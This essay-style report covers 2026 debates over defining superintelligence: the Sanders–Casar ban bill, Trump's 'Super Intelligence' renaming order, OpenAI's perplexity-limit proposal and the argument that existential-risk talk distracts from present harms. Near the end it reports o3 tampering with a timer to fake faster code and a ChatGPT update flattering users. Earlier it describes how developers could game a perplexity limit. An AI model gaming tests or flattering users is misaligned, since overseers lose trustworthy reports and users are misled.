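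The sponsors described the systems covered by the bill differently in different documents. A 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that merely "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any that somebody could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

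The difference between "match" and "beat" is roughly the difference between AGI and superintelligence. "Human performance" could mean an average person's or the best expert's. In late 2026, when AI was proving famous conjectures but still had odd gaps in its abilities, a prosecutor could have argued either way about whether the leading models met the summary's wording.

The drafters evidently didn't want to depend on that word alone, so they added two more tests. The first is a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", any one of which would make a system illegal. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people and to modify its own functions.

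Del Schlangen objected in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) that this list covers models already on the market. One of the traits is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors complained in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill would cover reckless as well as deliberate violations by people who develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. Schlangen also pointed out that the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears once in the bill, undefined, although Casar had been campaigning to ban the practice.

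This criticism seems right about the bill's text. Some supporters might be content with the result because they think today's models are already too dangerous, but the bill's title still describes only a small part of what it would prohibit.

The other test is computing power. The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a language model at six times the number of parameters times the number of *tokens*, the words and word fragments in its training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

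6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

operations, just over the line. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twice that in 2022. A company can do this sum before it starts training, which no definition of superintelligence allows. But the threshold measures effort, and as methods improve, developers will get more ability out of the same number of operations.

On Wednesday 2 December, after the midterm elections, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency and again called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026) reports that he planned to reintroduce the legislation the following year. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes him admitting that the experts' fears might be misplaced, then adding "I would rather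 be safe than sorry". By then "superintelligence", the word he wanted to put in a criminal law, had acquired a second official meaning.

### "Super Intelligence" by order

The day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. He then let his Truth Social followers choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" got 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order requiring agencies to use the term mentions no other consultation.

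Trump signed the order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The stated reason is that today's systems do much more than imitate human intelligence and increasingly "amplify human ingenuity". A White House fact sheet adds that the old name implies tools that only copy human thinking.

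The executive order renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but keeps the existing federal definition, which covers a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" to meet objectives set by people, including a spam filter. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

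The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a statutory definition of Super Intelligence, which might replace the one for AI. The deadline of 28 November was for sending a proposal to the president, not for publishing it. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still quoted only the borrowed definition.

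California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded within a day by ordering state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence" whatever term the federal government uses. A company that deals with both governments therefore has to keep track of two vocabularies that may not refer to the same systems. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, considers this a bigger problem for most organisations than the change of name itself.

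Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, raised an objection closer to the concerns of risk researchers. In early December he guaranteed that from the next year Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that had reached, or was close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu wants to reserve the term for something like Bostrom's meaning.

Federal agencies have mostly complied, though slowly. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a log of official web pages kept by the small site Inside the Suits, recorded 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on AI.gov on 2 October. By 29 October the page had a new title and no longer used "AI". Giella found that the State Department described an agreement on supply chains as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down the page. Trump has called people who still say "artificial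 intelligence" the enemy, but the order sets no deadline for agencies to switch.

### What the order does to a ban

| Text | Standard | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Hawley's 2025 bill | Matches or exceeds humans, and works by itself | Most domains |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Matches or exceeds humans | A broad range |
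| Sanders and Casar's bill | Exceeds humans | Most domains or tasks |
| Trump's order | None | Any prediction, recommendation or decision |

Under the order's definition, the Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit the development of spam filters. No court would read either bill that way, because judges apply the definitions that a law contains, and both bills have their own. The legal risk comes from Kratsios's draft. The sponsors' summary describes artificial superintelligence as "an artificial intelligence system" with certain abilities. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the federal code, consistent drafting would require a ban on any Super Intelligence system that is also a superintelligence.

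The political effect is harder to judge but probably more important. Campaigners who ask voters to help stop superintelligence now have to explain that they don't mean the Super Intelligence the White House is promoting, including to children in a national competition. Opponents of a ban can say that the country already has Super Intelligence and is benefiting from it. The new usage wouldn't weaken I. J. Good's argument or Bostrom's, but it would make them harder to look up and easier to confuse with something else. There was no sign of a plan behind this. Trump said on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be a little careful with it, so he hasn't dropped the older meaning completely.

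The order is also the closest thing to an experiment in the history of these terms. Nearly everyone who had changed terms before did so by choice, but the order required thousands of officials to use a new word while the legal definition stayed the same. If the word "superintelligence" by itself draws attention to godlike machines and the problem of controlling them, federal research programmes should start to shift toward those topics.

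The Department of Energy announced awards under its Genesis Mission to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but the projects so far are ordinary applied science. Half of the 12 that Giella counted in the announcement still have "AI" in their names. One project is about separating materials at interfaces, and another is an "AI expert" made up of several agents that reasons about what lies underground.

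It is only weak evidence, because barely two months had passed, the scientists had presumably designed their projects before the order, and existing grants are exempt. New calls for proposals will be a better test, and Wiley expects agencies to start using "SI" in them. A researcher could compare each programme's 2027 calls with its 2025 calls to see whether the problems changed or only the term. Word counts could mislead, because uses of "super intelligence" in federal documents must have risen enormously after September 2026, and the White House fact sheet applied the term retrospectively to a policy framework from that March.

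### A number instead of a name

When people can't agree on what a term covers, they can base limits on a measurement instead. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, in The Next Web, reported that the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on the suggestion of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

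To calculate it, a tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p1 to pn, then

perplexity = (1 / (p1 × p2 × … × pn))^(1/n)

Suppose the passage has four tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, so lower is better.

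Perplexity has an advantage over "AGI" and "superintelligence" because developers can forecast it. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, a tenfold increase in computing power reduced a model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, by about 11 per cent, so a perplexity of 4 would fall to about 3.4. A company could therefore estimate before training whether its next model would cross a limit. The limit would have to be precise, because a small difference in perplexity can reflect a tenfold difference in computing power.

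However, the score doesn't show where human ability lies. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were consistently worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, AI had passed the human level while it still failed at simple arithmetic. Somebody would have to set the limits by testing what models with each score can do, which again requires deciding which abilities matter.

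Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

The last of these is the most serious. Training a model to predict text lowers its perplexity. Reinforcement learning, the method that taught a program to drive a boat in circles for points, comes afterwards and rewards results such as a program that runs or a valid proof. It can make the model far more useful without improving its prediction of ordinary text, and sometimes makes that prediction worse. A company near the limit could therefore stop the text training early, use the rest of its computing power for reinforcement learning, and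 build a more capable system without breaking the rules.

A developer could also game the score without much difficulty, by training a model to predict badly on the kind of text that testers use and well on everything else. Testers could keep their passages secret, but they would also have to adjust for how each company divides text into tokens, which changes the score even when the model's knowledge is the same.

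Perplexity is also a property of one model. A thousand copies working together have the same perplexity as a single copy, and giving a model access to a laboratory or a bank account does not change its score. Companies that agreed to such a limit would control how well each model predicts text, but a network of permitted models, like the patchwork AGI that Tomašev and colleagues described, could keep growing without exceeding the limit.

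## Whether the labels drew attention away from other harms

The Statement on Superintelligence, the Sanders and Casar bill and OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit are all aimed at machines more capable than today's. Some critics think talk of such machines has done harm by keeping people from dealing with the AI they already have. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo published a complaint of this kind in *Nature* in 2016. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in June 2023 the journal's editors urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today".

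Written out as an argument, the charge goes like this:

1. "Singularity", "AGI" and "superintelligence" direct people's concern to a machine that doesn't exist yet.
2. Attention and money are limited.
3. So the harms AI already does, the power of the companies that build it and slow damage to society get less of both than they otherwise would.

The labels could have drawn attention away from other harms only if the two kinds of concern compete for the same attention. Someone who spends an hour reading about superintelligence might otherwise have spent it watching football rather than reading about AI's other harms. Worrying about one danger of a technology might also make people worry more about its other dangers. The effect could easily differ between newspaper readers, foundations and legislatures, so each should be considered separately.

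### Who makes the charge

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) makes the most sweeping version of this argument. It traces the goal of building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, and argues that the movement to build AGI harms marginalised groups and centralises power while using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Gebru and Torres thus treat this language more as a cover for harm than as a distraction from it. They want researchers to work instead on defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, from transhumanism to longtermism. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* asks whether the acronym is informative, which is a fair question because Gebru and Torres themselves object to vague labels.

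The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wrote in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". Its best example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed data centres' harm to the climate. He argued that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway, so AGI offers the best chance of solving it. The institute also complains that technical people are now treated as experts on hospitals and schools, ahead of nurses and parents.

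Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call the term AGI a way for technology companies to avoid accountability while they collect private and public money. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, reports that Tina Law, who studies technology policy, worries that inequality gets sidetracked when lobbyists talk to policymakers about AI killing everyone. David Krueger, who co-wrote *ARCHES*, accepts part of this criticism even though he believes that developers are on track to build AI that will kill everybody. In an interview with Heaven, he agreed that the industry's pursuit of AGI has led it to ignore problems such as better health care.

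O'Sullivan makes this argument most fully in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay in the magazine *Noema*. He contrasts the attention given to superintelligence with the neglect of warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and of moderators who view child abuse all day so that AI systems can learn to filter it. He thinks young researchers notice where the money and prestige are and choose their careers accordingly.

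These critics are objecting to two kinds of talk, promises and warnings. A promise like Schmidt's gives people a reason to put up with harm now for something better later, while a warning like the one from Law's lobbyists competes with other warnings for attention. Evidence about one kind may not apply to the other.

There is also some doubt about how much the labels themselves draw attention away from other harms. An interviewee in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories, which makes AGI easy to talk about even if the greatest risk lies elsewhere. That would be an effect of the stories rather than the labels. The AI Now Institute describes a case from long before "AGI" was in vogue. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme for general advances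 in AI that the institute calls a universally acknowledged failure. Military hopes and fear of Japan were enough to win support for it without the label.

### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI as an existential threat makes the public less concerned about the harm it does now. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's current harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

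Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and what impact they would have. If the existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms, those who read them should have rated these harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Difference in the first test | Difference in the third study |
|---|---|---|
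| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four results that pass the usual 5 per cent threshold, so they corrected for it. After the correction, only the rise of 0.18 was significant, and it counts against the critics' charge. The fall of 0.42, the only result in the table that supports the critics, narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in the larger third study. The existential headlines reliably made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants still rated immediate harms as more likely.

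A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, goes too far in concluding from this that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussing long-term risks doesn't *automatically* make people less alert to present ones. Her participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics are concerned about years of coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm highly without having to choose between them. And because the headlines varied the story but not the label, the experiment can't show whether "superintelligence" has a different effect from a plainer description of the same danger.

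People who campaign about AI have nearly the opposite complaint. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to keep people mobilised, and that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If it is that hard to interest the public in extinction, the subject is unlikely to distract them from other harms.

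*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that there could still be a trade-off within institutions. Foundations have limited money to give, and legislatures have limited time.

### Where the money went

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined many leading scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. If such warnings took money away from work on present harms, the organisations doing that work should have found it harder to raise funds afterwards. Early signs suggested they did not. The Ford Foundation, one of their main donors, increased its support for both the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded and where Hanna is director of research.

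| Recipient | Ford grant in 2021 | Ford grant in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |

The league's new grant was almost four times as large per year as its old one. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for efforts of this kind. Foundations take months to decide, so the August grants may have been planned before the extinction statement. A few grants also can't represent a whole field.

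Some grants on the other side were much larger. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and in 2019 it gave $55 million to start a centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and national security, though much of that centre's work has nothing to do with superintelligence. But these grants didn't obviously take money from work on other AI harms. Open Philanthropy was choosing between AI and causes such as malaria and farm animal welfare. If its staff had never heard of superintelligence, they would more likely have given the money to those causes than to audits of hiring software.

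Both sides can be right about the same figures if one is talking about amounts of funding and the other about shares. Suppose donors spend $8 million on present harms and $2 million on future ones, and a few years later they spend $10 million on each. Funding for present harms has grown by $2 million, but its share has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent. A journalist or minister looking for an expert is now much more likely to find one who works on future harms.

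Britain provides a better test because one government funded both kinds of work. In 2023 it put £100 million into its Frontier AI Taskforce, which studied the most advanced models, and £31 million into a university consortium on responsible AI. Ministers clearly cared more about the most advanced models, but they might not have given the £100 million to the consortium if there had been no taskforce. The consortium's £31 million was also new money.

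Companies have prioritized products over research on both superintelligence and present harms such as algorithmic bias. Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in March 2023, and OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. Researchers in the two fields might have blamed each other for a shortage of staff when both were competing with product development.

Heaven's complaint about resources concerns a partnership worth up to $100 billion that OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia announced in September 2025. That is about 500 times what the ten foundations had promised. Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at a health-care start-up, told Heaven that putting so much into something nebulous was "a huge missed opportunity". The premise that resources are limited is hard to dispute here, since the same engineers, chips and electricity can't serve two projects at once. But this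 money is for building AGI, and people who fear superintelligence mostly want less of it spent. The example therefore supports the charge against promises of AGI, but gives little support to the charge against warnings about superintelligence.

### What legislators did

O'Sullivan argues that political attention in the United States, Britain and the European Union has focused on speculative future systems. His American example is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. He grants that it covered civil rights, labour and competition, but says its strongest obligations fell on developers of very large models. This is a fair reading, though Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called the order "quite comprehensive", even though she had warned that month about attention shifting to hypothetical harms. President Trump had revoked the entire order by the time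 O'Sullivan wrote.

Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 better supports the claim that the labels drew attention away from other harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national policies were the best way to handle bias and misinformation. It makes some sense to use a summit for dangers that cross borders, provided that someone is in fact dealing with the other harms at home.

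European lawmakers added the newer concern to the older one. The European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021 around uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and legislators later added rules for general-purpose models. But in November 2025, three months after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. This is the outcome the critics fear. However, the Commission cited unfinished technical standards and the burden on business, reasons that would have been just as strong without any talk of superintelligence.

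Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped to motivate the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. It would have blocked state laws against biased hiring software as well as state laws on catastrophic risk. People worried about present harms opposed it, and so did people worried about future ones. Amodei, whose company warns about catastrophic risk, wrote against it in the *New York Times*. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

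### Gradual collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that present harms could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. Critics who say the labels drew attention away from present harms treat the two as competing concerns. She calls the usual idea of existential risk *decisive* risk, meaning an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In *accumulative* risk, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

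As a toy example, suppose that a society can survive any shock smaller than its resilience, which starts at 10. Each year AI-related disruptions take away 1 unit and repairs restore half a unit, so after twelve years resilience is down to 4. A shock of size 5, which the society would have survived in any of the first nine years, now brings it down. An investigator looking for the cause would find the shock, although it was no worse than earlier ones, and none of the yearly losses would have looked like an existential risk.

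Kasirzadeh's own scenario is set in 2040. Propaganda written by AI has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

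She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the speed at which Covid-19 became a global emergency. But the world also recovered, so the example partly supports the objection. She is less convincing on the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is an advantage because it forces people to monitor what is happening, but admits that researchers still need a way to tell when accumulated damage is becoming critical. Until they have one, almost any social problem could count as critical.

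Accumulative risk doesn't depend on AGI, superintelligence or the runaway progress of a singularity, although the final collapse may be quick. Critch and Krueger had already described risks that didn't require AGI or superintelligence, but their account still relied on "prepotent" AI, which nobody could stop. Kasirzadeh's account doesn't require unstoppable AI either. She doesn't claim that superintelligence is impossible, and she would keep centralised international controls for it, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. But she wants equal attention for research on how social harms compound, including computer simulations of their interactions. She also wants a network of agencies to monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

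This would bring work on bias and surveillance into existential risk research, but discrimination would count because of what it might eventually lead to. Many people who study discrimination think it already matters enough on its own.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject much more of the usual view of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so a "normal" technology can still be important. They use the word to mean that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its effects will take decades.

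"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products, and argues that different things limit the speed of each stage. The medical software company Epic, for example, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was in effect given the doctor's diagnosis. Mistakes like this make hospitals cautious. A technology can also have many users who spend little time on it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings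 around production lines.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject all three labels. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and they don't expect the fast takeoff that people associate with the singularity. They also doubt that AGI, defined as a system that can do all economically valuable work, marks a fixed threshold. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the task loses value and people move on to others, so the list of valuable tasks keeps changing.

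They therefore favour practical research: trials in which professionals use an AI product in realistic conditions, studies of how the technology spreads, and work that reduces uncertainty about its effects. They recommend guarding against catastrophes by making society resilient enough to absorb accidents and attacks, whichever AI system is involved.

This argument is compatible with the concerns of people who say the labels drew attention away from other harms. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend one another's work, notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI's downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality.

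*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that gradual impacts don't make AI a normal technology, because the impacts might be gradual only at first. This is a good objection, since exponential and hyperbolic growth look much the same early on. But it doesn't show that the slow start will end, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer their view as the median outcome, not a certainty.

### What the early agendas were good for

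Defenders of early AI risk research can argue that it raised problems that later appeared in real products. O'Sullivan concedes much of this. He compares the early work to medieval theology, but adds that its abstract reasoning "clarified questions of control, ethics and long-term risk" and informed later, more grounded discussions.

Reward hacking is the clearest case. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, reported that it had asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster, and o3 had tampered with the timer so that it would always show a fast result. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* that disables its own vision is a hypothetical example of the same behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company had added users' thumbs-up ratings to the model's training reward, and people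 tend to approve of flattery. The flattery was a present harm in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and it was also an instance of the old problem of a machine pursuing a badly chosen objective.

Research on social harms has also contributed methods to work on existential risk. Kasirzadeh points out that researchers first built interpretable models to deal with social risks such as discrimination, and that a later branch of this research, which tries to explain the inner mechanisms of neural networks, is now used to address existential risk.

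The defence supports working on the problems more than it supports using the labels. Amodei, Olah and their colleagues deliberately avoided talk of superintelligence in *Concrete Problems*. MIRI's work on how a machine could trust its successor's proofs, which depended much more on the idea of superintelligence, has no comparable use in today's products. A useful result also doesn't show that the same researchers couldn't have done more good elsewhere.

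### Whether AGI was a mirage

Several of these critics also argued that AGI was not on its way. Heaven called a machine smarter than people at everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". The AI Now Institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. It also endorsed the view that AI can't create anything, only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made.

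That last view was wrong. In November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, was proved with AI, which had no existing proof to remix.

The same problem appears in the older literature on risk. Kasirzadeh retells a thought experiment attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The proof arrived without any such takeover. This shows that a machine can have the ability without the behaviour Minsky feared, though it doesn't refute him, because his point was about a machine that pursues its goal without limit.

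Narayanan and Kapoor's view has held up better than the claim that AI can't create, because they allowed for sudden advances in methods. They expected delays to come from testing on patients, customers and institutions, which a mathematical proof doesn't require. But their remark that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest has dated quickly, now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. It is too early to check their prediction that the wider economy will take decades to change.

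Whether AI can do these things is a separate question from whether the labels diverted attention. Whether AGI ever arrives has no bearing on whether legislators neglected warehouse workers whose devices time their breaks, or on the Ford Foundation's increase in grants in 2023. The prospects for AGI do affect how much attention future machines deserve, and therefore whether any shift towards them was a mistake, but someone would first have to show that the shift took attention away from other work.
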